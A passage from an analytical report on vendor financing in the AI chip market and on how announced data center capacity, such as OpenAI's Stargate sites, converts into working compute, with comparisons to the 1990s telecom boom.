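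The Bank of England does add debt and commitments together, but for a different purpose. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that the Bank put the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion and said this was not an estimate of losses. The sum makes sense as a ceiling on what the companies might have to pay. It can't be compared directly with the Fed's total because the Bank's list includes SpaceX and leaves out Nvidia and Broadcom.

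The Fed was mainly worried about who would bear the losses. Cape Fear Advisors quotes the Fed's warning that the large companies' exposure "may be substantially larger than suggested by their on-balance-sheet liabilities". The $3 trillion figure therefore helps in judging how far a failure could spread, but it can't show what share of chip orders suppliers support.

### Would the orders shrink?

Some buyers need the support. Nvidia guaranteed the Ohio leases because OpenAI lacked a credit rating that would satisfy lenders. The bitcoin miners that leased sites to Fluidstack gave Google rights to buy their shares in return for its guarantees, and companies rarely give up equity for help they don't need. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports the Fed's finding that chipmakers can also guarantee the future value of chips so that lenders will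 accept the chips as collateral.

Without supplier financing, the buyers might still have placed these orders by borrowing at a higher rate, or they might have ordered less. Investors have been very willing to fund AI. Lichtenberg reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. That is almost nine times the $78 billion of Nvidia support in the middle estimate. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that its $599 billion figure uses a different definition, so it isn't part of the $680 billion.

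Some borrowers may be unable to get loans even when total lending is high. Companies with investment-grade credit issued most of the debt the Fed counted, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese business press summary of the Fed's report. The Bank of England found that weaker borrowers face higher costs when they refinance. If Nvidia stopped supporting neoclouds, the bond investors who lend to Microsoft might not lend to the neoclouds instead.

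If a neocloud dropped its order, another customer, most likely a hyperscaler, might take the chips. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Their combined total is as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The four companies would have to spend about 11% more to replace all $78 billion of Nvidia's support.

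They could probably raise that much, but they would have to borrow it. A November 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper on ten large US technology companies found that the data center builders among them were investing almost as much as their operations brought in and relying more on debt, while chipmakers still paid for their own expansion, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that the building boom had already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more than their operations brought in.

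A hyperscaler would also have to want the chips. If one neocloud lost Nvidia's support for reasons specific to that company, its customers would still need compute, and a hyperscaler could buy the chips to serve those customers. But if suppliers cut back because AI revenue had fallen short across the industry, hyperscalers would be losing customers too and would have less reason to buy.

Suppliers could tighten financing without ending it. Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive in November 2026, said the company would remain selective about future financing, according to International Business Times. Lucent's revenue fell sharply after it tightened its financing in late 2000, but its start-up customers were losing every other source of funding at the same time.

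The second premise is therefore true of OpenAI's Ohio site and of many neoclouds. It is weaker for the market as a whole, at least while richer companies are willing to buy the chips that poorer ones give up.

### Can users' payments replace the support?

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times that of a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

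OpenAI's customers therefore paid for a little less than half of what it spent that quarter. If its costs stopped growing, its revenue would cover them in about eight months if it kept tripling each year, but never if it stayed flat. Two months of flat revenue are too few to tell which is more likely, and costs will rise as OpenAI's new data centers open.

In September, OpenAI's annualized revenue was widely reported as $70 billion. Counting sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, added $20 billion to that figure, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). Suppose a business pays a cloud company $100 to use a lab's model, and the cloud company passes $60 to the lab. The lab receives the same $60 either way, but it reports $100 in revenue and a $40 cost if it counts the sale in full, and $60 in revenue if it counts only its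 share.

Revenue that includes the partner's share is a better measure of what end users will pay for AI, but revenue without it is a better guide to what the lab can spend on its own compute, since the partner keeps its share and may use it to pay for the servers that run the model. Comparing Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's $50 billion would overstate Anthropic's relative size, because Anthropic's figure includes the partners' share and OpenAI's doesn't.

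Anthropic is spending about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. To a cloud company this is strong demand, but its quality depends on whether the money comes from Anthropic's customers or its investors.

Venture funds and public shareholders can cover a lab's losses, so a lab that loses money doesn't necessarily depend on suppliers. But these investors also expect users to pay eventually, and their money can only delay finding out whether users will.

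Users would have to pay about $76 billion a year to recover the cost of one year's purchases of Nvidia hardware and the buildings and power equipment it needs, before electricity, staff, interest or profit. That is about one and a half times OpenAI's annualized revenue, and the next year's purchases would add a similar amount or more. The estimate assumes that the hardware lasts five years and the buildings 15. It combines Nvidia's $330 billion of data center sales with about $150 billion of buildings and power equipment, based on Epoch AI's cost figures for a typical site.

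The labs don't have to cover all of this. Hyperscalers also use AI chips for search, advertising and their own software, and rent them to other businesses. Some of the benefit is hard to see because it appears as higher advertising revenue, not as payments for AI. That makes it easy to underestimate what AI earns, but a hyperscaler could use the same argument to justify chips that earn nothing.

#### Rental prices and utilization

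Rental prices can reveal weak demand sooner than chip orders do. A neocloud with idle chips can cut its price the same day, but it may already be under contract for its next order.

A falling rental price for old chips doesn't always mean weak demand, because it can also reflect better new chips. Suppose a new chip does three times as much work as an old one and rents for $6 an hour. Nobody should pay much more than $2 an hour for the old one, even if demand is very strong. Customers may be scarce if it rents for only $1, while a price of $3 probably means they are taking whatever chips they can get. It is therefore more useful to compare the price per unit of computing on old and new chips.

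Advertised hourly prices also cover only part of the market. A lab with a five-year contract keeps paying the agreed price even if the hourly rate halves. The neocloud supplying it may look financially healthy until the contract ends, and then find that nobody will pay the old price.

Utilization can mean either the share of chips customers have rented or the share of time the chips spend running workloads. Under a take-or-pay contract, the rented share can be 100% while the chips run workloads much less of the time. Full data centers are therefore good evidence that a neocloud has contracts but weaker evidence that the labs need all the capacity they are paying for.

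Nvidia's accounts would give little early warning if neoclouds were struggling to find customers. Most of its guarantees haven't taken effect, and its first payments for unused capacity aren't due until its fiscal year 2028.

### How long chips keep their value

Estimates of the useful life of AI hardware range from four to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). The difference has a large effect on reported profits. A company that spreads the cost of $1 billion of chips over six years records an expense of $167 million a year, compared with $250 million a year over four years. For Nvidia's $330 billion of yearly data center sales, the shorter life would add about $28 billion a year to its customers' expenses.

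People who expect AI chips to have a short useful life point to the pace of new products. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Each new generation does more computing for the same electricity, so owners of old chips have to cut their prices to compete. *Where Are They Now?* (PREA Quarterly, 2026), a review of data center financing, describes chips that lose value faster than their leases run.

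People who expect chips to have a longer useful life reply that a chip still works after a better one comes out. Its owner can move it from training the newest models to simpler jobs, and somebody will rent it while compute is scarce.

The two sides are partly talking about different questions, namely how long a chip is worth running and whether it earns enough to repay the loan used to buy it. Suppose an old chip rents for $1 an hour and costs 40 cents an hour to run. It is worth running because it earns 60 cents an hour, but if the owner needs $2 an hour to repay the loan, the owner will default. The chip can therefore have a useful life of six years even if the loan goes bad in the third.

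A forecaster of total compute should therefore pay most attention to how long chips are worth running, while a lender should focus on how long they earn enough to repay their cost. Vendor financing is exposed to the risk that chips stop earning enough too soon. A chipmaker that guarantees the future value of its customers' chips also has a conflict of interest, since each better product it launches lowers the value of the chips it has guaranteed.

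### The comparison with telecom

The Fed compared the data center boom to the telecom boom of the 1990s and, according to 樊, thinks investment may soon be growing faster than it did then. The two booms differ in ways that matter for demand.

The suppliers are much stronger financially this time. In its last two years of growth, Lucent reported profits while its operations used up cash. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter and returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders. Two quarters of profit at that rate would exceed the most it could owe under its guarantees, $118 billion. Nvidia can afford to keep supporting its customers during a downturn, whereas Lucent had to stop.

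Nvidia's commitments to buy from its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. The products Nvidia sold in the October quarter cost it about $29 billion to make. At that rate, it would take more than three years to use up what it has promised to buy. Nvidia expects to grow, so it should need less time, but the commitments would be expensive if orders fell. They also mean that factories are expanding partly because Nvidia trusts its customers' orders.

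Telecom carriers installed far more capacity than they used, leaving much of their fiber without traffic. An AI company has little reason to buy chips and leave them unused, because chips lose value from the start. Buyers could still order more than they can use profitably, but nothing in the AI market resembles long-distance fiber, whose potential capacity grew at least 25 times as much as demand.

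Debt has so far paid for a smaller share of the AI boom than of the telecom boom. Listed US carriers' debt grew by about $225 billion between 1995 and 2000, equal to more than half their capital spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were on course to issue between $228 billion and $296 billion of bonds in 2026, according to EconoTimes's comparison of debt measures. The higher figure is only two-fifths of the first four companies' planned spending. Neoclouds borrow a larger share of what they spend, and the hyperscalers are catching up. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues to more than double in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

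AI hardware ages much faster than fiber. Spare fiber could sit unused for five or ten years until traffic caught up, but a chip left idle for five years may be worth almost nothing. An AI glut would therefore waste a larger share of the money invested than a fiber glut, but it would also end sooner. If a fifth of the chips wore out or became obsolete each year, buyers would have to start ordering again within a few years to keep the capacity they had.

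Finally, AI hardware has fewer buyers than telecom equipment did. Hyperscalers accounted for 56% of Nvidia's data center sales in the October quarter, while the telecom suppliers sold to dozens of carriers, many of them small. The largest AI buyers are much less likely to fail than those carriers were, but a change in one buyer's plans would affect total demand much more. Many of the hyperscalers' plans also depend on the same few AI labs, so their orders reflect fewer independent judgements than the number of hyperscalers suggests.

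The telecom comparison is therefore weakest on supplier strength and capacity use. It is stronger on debt, where the gap is closing. AI is worse off than telecom on asset life and reliance on a few buyers.

### The case for each view

Orders could overstate demand even without fraud or reckless lending. OpenAI spends about twice as much as its customers pay it. It has signed contracts that assume much higher revenue, and cloud companies are borrowing to build for those contracts. Suppliers provide financial support when ordinary lenders hesitate, although that hesitation would normally begin to correct the market. PREA Quarterly describes the result as "circular financing where growth collateralizes more growth". As long as the support continues, orders and suppliers' profits rise and the suppliers' stakes in their customers gain value, which gives them more money and more reason to invest.

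The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, supports part of this case. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Faisal reports. According to EconoTimes, the Bank also pointed out that large companies can be investors, customers and suppliers at the same time, and that financing vehicles can borrow against the income expected from long-term commitments. If one company then cuts its plans, several others may lose revenue, collateral and investors together. In a New York Fed survey that autumn, 87% of 23 market professionals named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50% of 20 in the spring.

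The Bank, though, is concerned with how losses would spread, and its evidence doesn't show that people want less AI than companies are building. In its report, the Bank also found that AI investment was supporting global growth.

Those who think the orders are sound can point out that most of the money doesn't come from suppliers. Hyperscalers buy more than half of Nvidia's data center products, and for years they paid mainly out of earnings. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year. Nvidia's high margins let it absorb losses on the customers it finances, so it has good reason to help a young market grow before banks are ready to lend to it. On this view, suppliers are using their better knowledge of the market to fund demand early, and users' payments will grow enough to support it.

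This second case explains why suppliers lend, but it is less convincing on whether demand will last. Nvidia can profit from a deal even if the customer later fails, as long as the customer buys enough chips first. Its willingness to invest is therefore weaker evidence of lasting demand than that of a bank, which profits only if it is repaid. The hyperscalers' purchases are better evidence because they would bear most of the loss. But each hyperscaler may also expect to lead the market they are competing for, a mistake once made by ten telecom carriers with separate fiber networks.

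On present evidence, suppliers support a material share of orders. Without that support, the weaker buyers would order much less, though total orders would probably fall less. It is still unclear whether users' payments will grow fast enough, and this matters more than the other two premises.

### If only some of the premises hold

Suppose suppliers support a quarter of orders, but richer companies would buy any chips that the supported customers gave up. Total orders would then be a fair guide to demand. Forecasters could keep their estimate of how much compute will exist but would have to change their estimate of who will own it.

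If instead nobody replaced half of the supported orders, total orders would fall by about 12%. Nvidia's revenue grew by 103% over the past year, so a loss of that size would undo a little over two months of growth. The direct effect of losing suppliers' money would therefore be modest relative to the market's growth. The effect would be larger if other investors took the withdrawal as a warning and also stopped funding AI companies.

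If those orders depend on supplier financing but users' payments grow in time, the financing will have covered a temporary shortfall, and the orders will have been early rather than excessive. A forecast for 2030 might be right even though the buyers could have run out of money in 2027. The risk of running out would be greatest in the years before their revenue caught up.

Present orders could overstate lasting demand even if suppliers supported only a small share of them. If users' payments turned out to be far too low to justify the spending, hyperscalers and outside investors would have overestimated demand when investing their own money. This is close to what happened in telecom. A forecaster who subtracted supplier-backed orders and treated the rest as safe would miss most of the overstatement.

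## From announced capacity to working compute

Chips add to the world's compute only once they are running in a building with enough electricity. Most forecasts start from an announcement, a contract or a sale, and assume that the capacity will be working on schedule. To check that assumption, a forecaster needs a conversion rate, which is the share of capacity at a given stage that is working by a given date.

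### The stages of a project

| Stage | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Announced | A company has publicly named a site or an amount of capacity, and can still drop it at little cost |
| Contracted | A customer has signed a binding agreement to lease or buy a stated amount (a letter of intent isn't enough) |
| Financed | Lenders and investors have committed enough money to finish the buildings and fill them with computers |
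| Under construction | Builders have started on the foundations |
| Powered | The site can draw a stated amount of electricity and get rid of the heat |
| Working | Chips are in place, connected and able to run customers' jobs |

Projects don't always go through the stages in this order. In New Mexico, builders were laying foundations for an OpenAI site before its developers had permits for the power supply.

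*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggests a test for whether an announcement is serious. A project leaves its riskiest phase once the developer has secured at least two, and preferably three, of land, a source of power and permits. The developer also needs to put down deposits on equipment with long delivery times. Data City, for example, a planned 5-gigawatt campus with 300 megawatts due in 2026, looks weak by this test. Its developer had published no news since the announcement, and satellite images showed no work on the site.

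A gigawatt can also mean different amounts of computing, depending on whether it refers to IT power or facility power. IT power is what the computers and their networks can draw, while facility power also includes cooling, lighting and other overheads. The developer of an OpenAI site in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts to about 2 gigawatts of facility power.

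Cost per gigawatt also depends on which measure of power is used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, and the group's current figure is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The underlying cost is roughly the same in all three. A reader who confuses the first two could conclude that $100 billion buys 3.3 gigawatts of server power when it buys 2.3.

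### One gigawatt counted five times

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 megawatts of IT power on November 1, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The site is on a campus owned by Lancium. According to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, Crusoe built the eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI. Oracle owns the chips, which Nvidia made. All five companies could truthfully include the 824 megawatts in their own totals, and a forecaster who added those totals would count the site as 4.1 gigawatts.

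A project can also appear twice because companies announce it twice. SB Energy announced a $3 billion campus in Milam County, Texas, in May 2025. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* reports that in September 2025 OpenAI named Milam County as one of its new sites, also with SB Energy.

OpenAI's largest deals overlap in the same way. Stargate, its main US building program, has seven sites with a planned total of about 9.6 gigawatts. OpenAI has also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). This is the Ohio campus that Nvidia put at 8 gigawatts, and the difference may be cooling and other overheads. OpenAI also has plans for about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and 6 gigawatts of AMD chips.

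OpenAI's 18 gigawatts of chips and 20 gigawatts of sites add up to about 38 gigawatts, but many of the chips will presumably go into those sites. The real total is probably closer to 20 than to 38. It could be somewhat higher, because OpenAI also rents capacity elsewhere.

Forecasters can avoid most double counting by counting at only one link in the chain. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the separate datasets that Epoch AI keeps for chips sold, chips owned and chips used. Counting by user is the hardest because one site can have several users. For example, SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the chips at its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis but shares them with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

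### How the main forecasts are made

#### Chip sales

Forecasts based on chip sales use data from a late stage of the buildout, when the hardware already exists. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, additions grew about sixfold. Epoch AI's older estimate, that the total stock had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, includes the 2023 surge, so a forecaster who still uses it will project too much growth.

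Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI found some signs of this but couldn't rule out an ordinary lull between chip generations, because its data ended in July, before Nvidia had recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips.

Chips add to working compute only after they are installed. In its site estimates, Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts operating one quarter after it is sold. At the current growth rate, the latest quarter's sales make up about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold. If every chip took one more quarter to install, working compute would be about a fifth lower than estimated from sales, and Nvidia's revenue would not reflect the delay.

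#### Satellites and permits

Epoch AI's tracking of large sites relies on projects that are at least under construction. Its researchers use satellite images to identify the cooling equipment and count the fans, then estimate how much heat the equipment can remove:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit stated. But about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Applying that factor to Colossus 2, which had an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power in September 2026, gives a likely range of about 680 to 1,320 megawatts.

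The figures also go out of date quickly. By the end of November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, so the September figure would have been 24% too low.

A data center's electrical capacity is easier to estimate than its computing power. On November 6, Epoch AI changed its view of which chips Huawei had installed at a site in Wuhu, China. Its estimate of the site's computing power fell by 45%, while its estimate of the electrical capacity hardly changed, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

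Site tracking is a poor way to estimate the total IT power of the world's AI data centers. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and it estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. If the remaining sites use chips similar to those at the tracked sites, the world total could be from 20 to 52 gigawatts.

#### Spending plans

Company budgets fall somewhere between the contracted and financed stages. The four largest hyperscalers together plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, which would pay for about 19 gigawatts at $38 billion a gigawatt. They won't get that much AI capacity in 2026, because some of the money goes to ordinary servers and warehouses, and some to buildings that will open in 2027 or 2028.

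The assumption that these budgets are fully financed is also becoming less safe. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

#### Bank and consultancy projections

Long-range projections often start from expected demand and assume that enough data centers will be built to meet it, so they may not be based on actual projects at any stage. They vary greatly, even allowing for differences in what they cover. Gartner, a research company, expected electricity demand from all data centers, not only those for AI, to double by 2030, according to a list of sources from Columbia Business School. Europe 2031 forecasts that AI data center capacity will grow twelvefold between 2026 and 2031.

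Even a single careful projection can have a wide range. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centers would use 6.7% to 12% of US electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023.

Some investors seem to rely on announcements. A paper by Oxford researchers and the financial company Marex found that prices for copper, transformers and electrical steel were responding more to announced plans than to what builders were delivering, according to Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026). One co-author calls the inflated capacity "bragawatts".

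### What happened to Stargate

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank launched Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion plan to build 10 gigawatts. Six months later, the new company behind it had made no deal to build a data center and had cut its near-term goal, according to PYMNTS's *Stargate Dials Back Near-Term Goal Amid Disagreement Over Data Center Sites*. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* reports that the plan had reached nearly 7 gigawatts and $400 billion by September 2025, after OpenAI named five more sites. Most of the new capacity came from Oracle's agreement with OpenAI, worth more than $300 billion over five years, according to E&E News' *Trump-backed ‘Stargate’ project unveils plans for 5 AI sites*.

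The planned sizes below are Epoch AI's estimates of facility power from April 2026.

| Stargate site | Planned gigawatts | Latest known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | All planned capacity working in November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Roof going onto the first building in April |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Foundations under way by April |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | First building framed in March, nothing working in July |
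| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundations under way by April |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundations under way by April |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Some land cleared by April |

In April, 0.6 of the 9.6 gigawatts, or about 6%, were working. Abilene's completion doubled that to about 12.5%, assuming that no other site had opened. Five of the other six sites aren't due to be finished until the end of 2028, so the low percentage doesn't mean that the project has failed. But the percentage overstates how quickly Stargate turns announced capacity into working capacity, because builders started work at Abilene in the second quarter of 2024, months before the Stargate announcement. In April, none of the sites started after the announcement had any working capacity.

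Builders at Abilene finished the first two buildings in 12 months, the shortest time in Cleanview's records, according to its *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Epoch AI predicted in November 2025 that the site would pass 1 gigawatt of facility power in July 2026, but it did so around November 1, about four months late.

Observers can also exaggerate the delays. Tom's Hardware reported that the whole Shackelford County campus was due in late 2026 and that satellite images showed only one of its ten buildings taking shape. According to Epoch AI, the developer had promised only the first building by then. SynMax, which analyzed the images, thought 2027 was more realistic even for that building, but a delay of a few months to one building is much smaller than the Tom's Hardware report implied.

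OpenAI's plans have kept changing. In August 2026, a problem with the utility forced it to delay a $20 billion data center in Georgia (Skibell, 2026, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*). By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts to use while their gigawatt projects were under construction (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*). About 40 such sites would make up a gigawatt. After candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won in the November elections, OpenAI discussed revising the capacity it expects in 2027 as a result, according to *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (Radar Digital, 2026).

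### Conversion rates for other projects

The most quoted estimate, from the data company Sightline Climate, is that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 will be late. Sightline counted at least 16 gigawatts due that year across 140 projects, TechSpot reports. In February, only 5 gigawatts, or 31%, were under construction. Up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

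Another company, Currence, seemed to confirm this in July. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) gives Currence's figures as 16 gigawatts due, 5 under construction and 11 with no visible progress. These match the first company's figures from five months earlier. It is very unlikely that no developer started work in that time, so the two companies probably used the same data, and forecasters should count them as one source.

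Knuhtsen and colleagues think the estimate is badly wrong. By their count, two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Their own forecast of what North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months, and their forecast for rented data centers by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis, which sells this forecast, has an interest in calling rivals' data poor, and a forecast that doesn't change can still be wrong. But their explanation is convincing. Sightline seems to track large public announcements, many of them from inexperienced developers, and those are the projects most likely to slip.

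Both may therefore be right about different groups of projects. A forecaster should expect a third to a half of the announced capacity due in a given year to be delayed or cancelled, but a much smaller share for projects that have land, power and permits.

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five sites, all already under construction, would pass 1 gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. Its current figures for IT power, with its usual allowances for overhead, suggest that three had done so by the end of November 2026: Colossus 2, Abilene and the New Carlisle site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's site near Atlanta were at about 0.8 gigawatts each. This gives a rough conversion rate of 60% of sites, four months after the last forecast date.

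The same forecasts did better on total capacity. The five sites had about 5.7 gigawatts between them, more than the 5 that Epoch AI's forecast required, because Colossus 2 had grown far past 1 gigawatt. Errors at single sites can cancel out in a total, so a forecast of world compute can be accurate even if it is wrong about the particular building a lab is waiting for.

Results for 2025 fall between these estimates. Currence found that over a quarter of the capacity due that year missed its date and that developers quietly postponed another 10% of projects. That leaves roughly two-thirds on time, though this estimate combines a share of capacity with a share of projects. A late project can still be useful. The cloud company Nebius was due to have 100 megawatts in New Jersey by the end of 2025 but had about 25. Its first 50-megawatt building was complete by January or February 2026.

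Cancellations are less common than delays, but they are increasing. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local opposition stopped 16 US projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. The 16 projects were worth $64 billion, which would have paid for about 2 gigawatts of data centers with computers included, or about 5 gigawatts of buildings alone. That is 1% to 3% of the 190 gigawatts that Currence says developers have announced since 2024. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a larger figure of $130 billion for the first quarter, but it includes delays as well as cancellations, so the lower third-quarter figure doesn't show that opposition has weakened.

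Nobody can yet calculate a conversion rate for those 190 gigawatts, since most of them aren't due until after 2026. Other counts lack a starting total. For example, MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that work hadn't begun on 387 projects from 2024 and 149 from 2023, but not how many projects had started. Calculating a proper rate requires a fixed list of projects with their original dates. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) describes one such list, which tracks more than 350 large projects since 2021 against their initial plans.

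Requests to connect to the electricity grid are the least reliable evidence. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Over 87% of this was for data centers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 gigawatts as phantom demand. If they are right, only about an eighth of the capacity requested for data centers is real.

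### Power, permits, chips and money

A delay caused by a shortage of money needs a different remedy from one caused by a shortage of power or chips. The resources sitting idle are often a clue to the cause.

| Cause of delay | What stands idle | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Power or permits | Chips, and sometimes finished buildings | On-site generators, another location or more time |
| Memory or chip packaging | Buildings with power | More factory capacity |
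| Money | Land, power and equipment that others could use | A new investor, a supplier's guarantee or a richer tenant |

#### A site short of gas

Oracle's New Mexico site for OpenAI was supposed to open in late 2026, powered by two gas plants of its own. Each plant had to emit less than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year to avoid a stricter permit, but state regulators found that one could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. The regulators ordered a public hearing and received about 7,155 comments.

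In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which emit much less. The fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline, which the state had refused to let cross public land. In May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power to 2029, although in June Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027. In November, Epoch AI still expected the whole site to be finished in 2028.

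More credit from a supplier wouldn't have sped up the pipeline, and it might have made the delay more expensive. A developer that has borrowed $12 billion at 7% for a gigawatt of finished buildings pays $840 million a year in interest while it waits for electricity.

#### Equipment and chips

Money can help companies get electrical equipment, but only slowly. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that several major manufacturers have sold out their main products for three to four years, and that one part of a large transformer takes three to five years to arrive. Buyers of on-site power systems typically pay 10% to 15% in advance to keep their place in the queue, so a company that is short of cash in 2026 may not get its power until years later. The delay will look like an equipment shortage, although it began because the company lacked cash.

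Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the processors themselves, limited chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI. More buildings or more loans to customers wouldn't have produced any more chips that year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that buying a large number of chips takes about half a year, building a data center takes one to two years, building a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three, and building a new chip factory takes four to five.

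#### An expansion short of money

The Abilene site is the clearest case in which money may have been the problem. OpenAI had planned to expand it from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the plan in March 2026. Bloomberg attributed the decision to funding constraints and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its own needs, according to a report relayed by digibanglatech.news in *OpenAI, Oracle Drop Data Center Expansion Plan in Texas 'Stargate' Project* (2026). TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* reports that OpenAI's Sachin Katti said the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere.

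Microsoft then agreed to take the neighbouring 900 megawatts, which a permit delay would have prevented. Total compute may not have fallen, but OpenAI lost its claim on a site next to one it was already using.

Physical shortages can hide weak demand in the same way. Suppose a factory can make 100 units a year and has orders for 130. If customers who depended on supplier financing cancel 25 units, the factory still makes 100, because it has 105 orders left. If they cancel 40, output falls to 90. A forecaster watching only deliveries would therefore not see the drop in demand until orders fell below capacity.

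### Where suppliers' money distorts forecasts most

Supplier financing has the largest effect on the early stages, when a promise of money can create a number before anyone has built anything.

| Input | Distortion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements and letters of intent | Very large | Both the supplier and the customer can still back out, as happened with Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI |
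| Signed contracts | Large | A supplier's investment or guarantee may be the reason the customer could sign |
| Neoclouds' spending plans | Large | The budget may depend on a supplier's shares or promises to rent |
| Hyperscalers' spending plans | Moderate | Their own earnings pay for much of it, but some of their tenants rely on suppliers |
| Growth in chip sales | Moderate | The trend continues only if buyers keep finding money |
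| Sites under construction | Small to moderate | The work is real, but the developer may not have the money to finish |
| Past chip sales | Small | The chips exist, whoever paid for them |
| Powered sites with working chips | Very small | A default would change the owner or user before it changed the amount of compute |

The most reliable inputs cover the shortest periods. Data on working sites cover only the present, and data on construction cover the next two or three years. Forecasts of compute for 2030 have to rely mainly on announcements, contracts and extrapolated trends, which vendor financing can inflate much more easily.

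## Putting financing risk into a forecast of compute

To account for financing risk, forecasters need a count of existing capacity, the share of each kind of project that will be working by a chosen date (its conversion rate), and a rough probability that lenders and suppliers will pull back before then. They don't have to predict which AI company will run out of money. Nobody has measured how many AI data centers survive a financing shock, so the conversion rates in the worked example are illustrative.

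### Why fewer installations needn't mean less compute

Working capacity is a stock, like the number of cars on the road:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity − retirements + new installations

Suppose the world has 30 gigawatts (GW) of working AI capacity, and owners retire a fifth of it, or 6 GW, in a year. If they install 20 GW that year, capacity grows by 47%, to 44 GW. If a financing shock halves installations to 10 GW, capacity still grows, but only by 13%, to 34 GW. Capacity would shrink only if installations fell by more than 70%, to below the 6 GW that owners retire.

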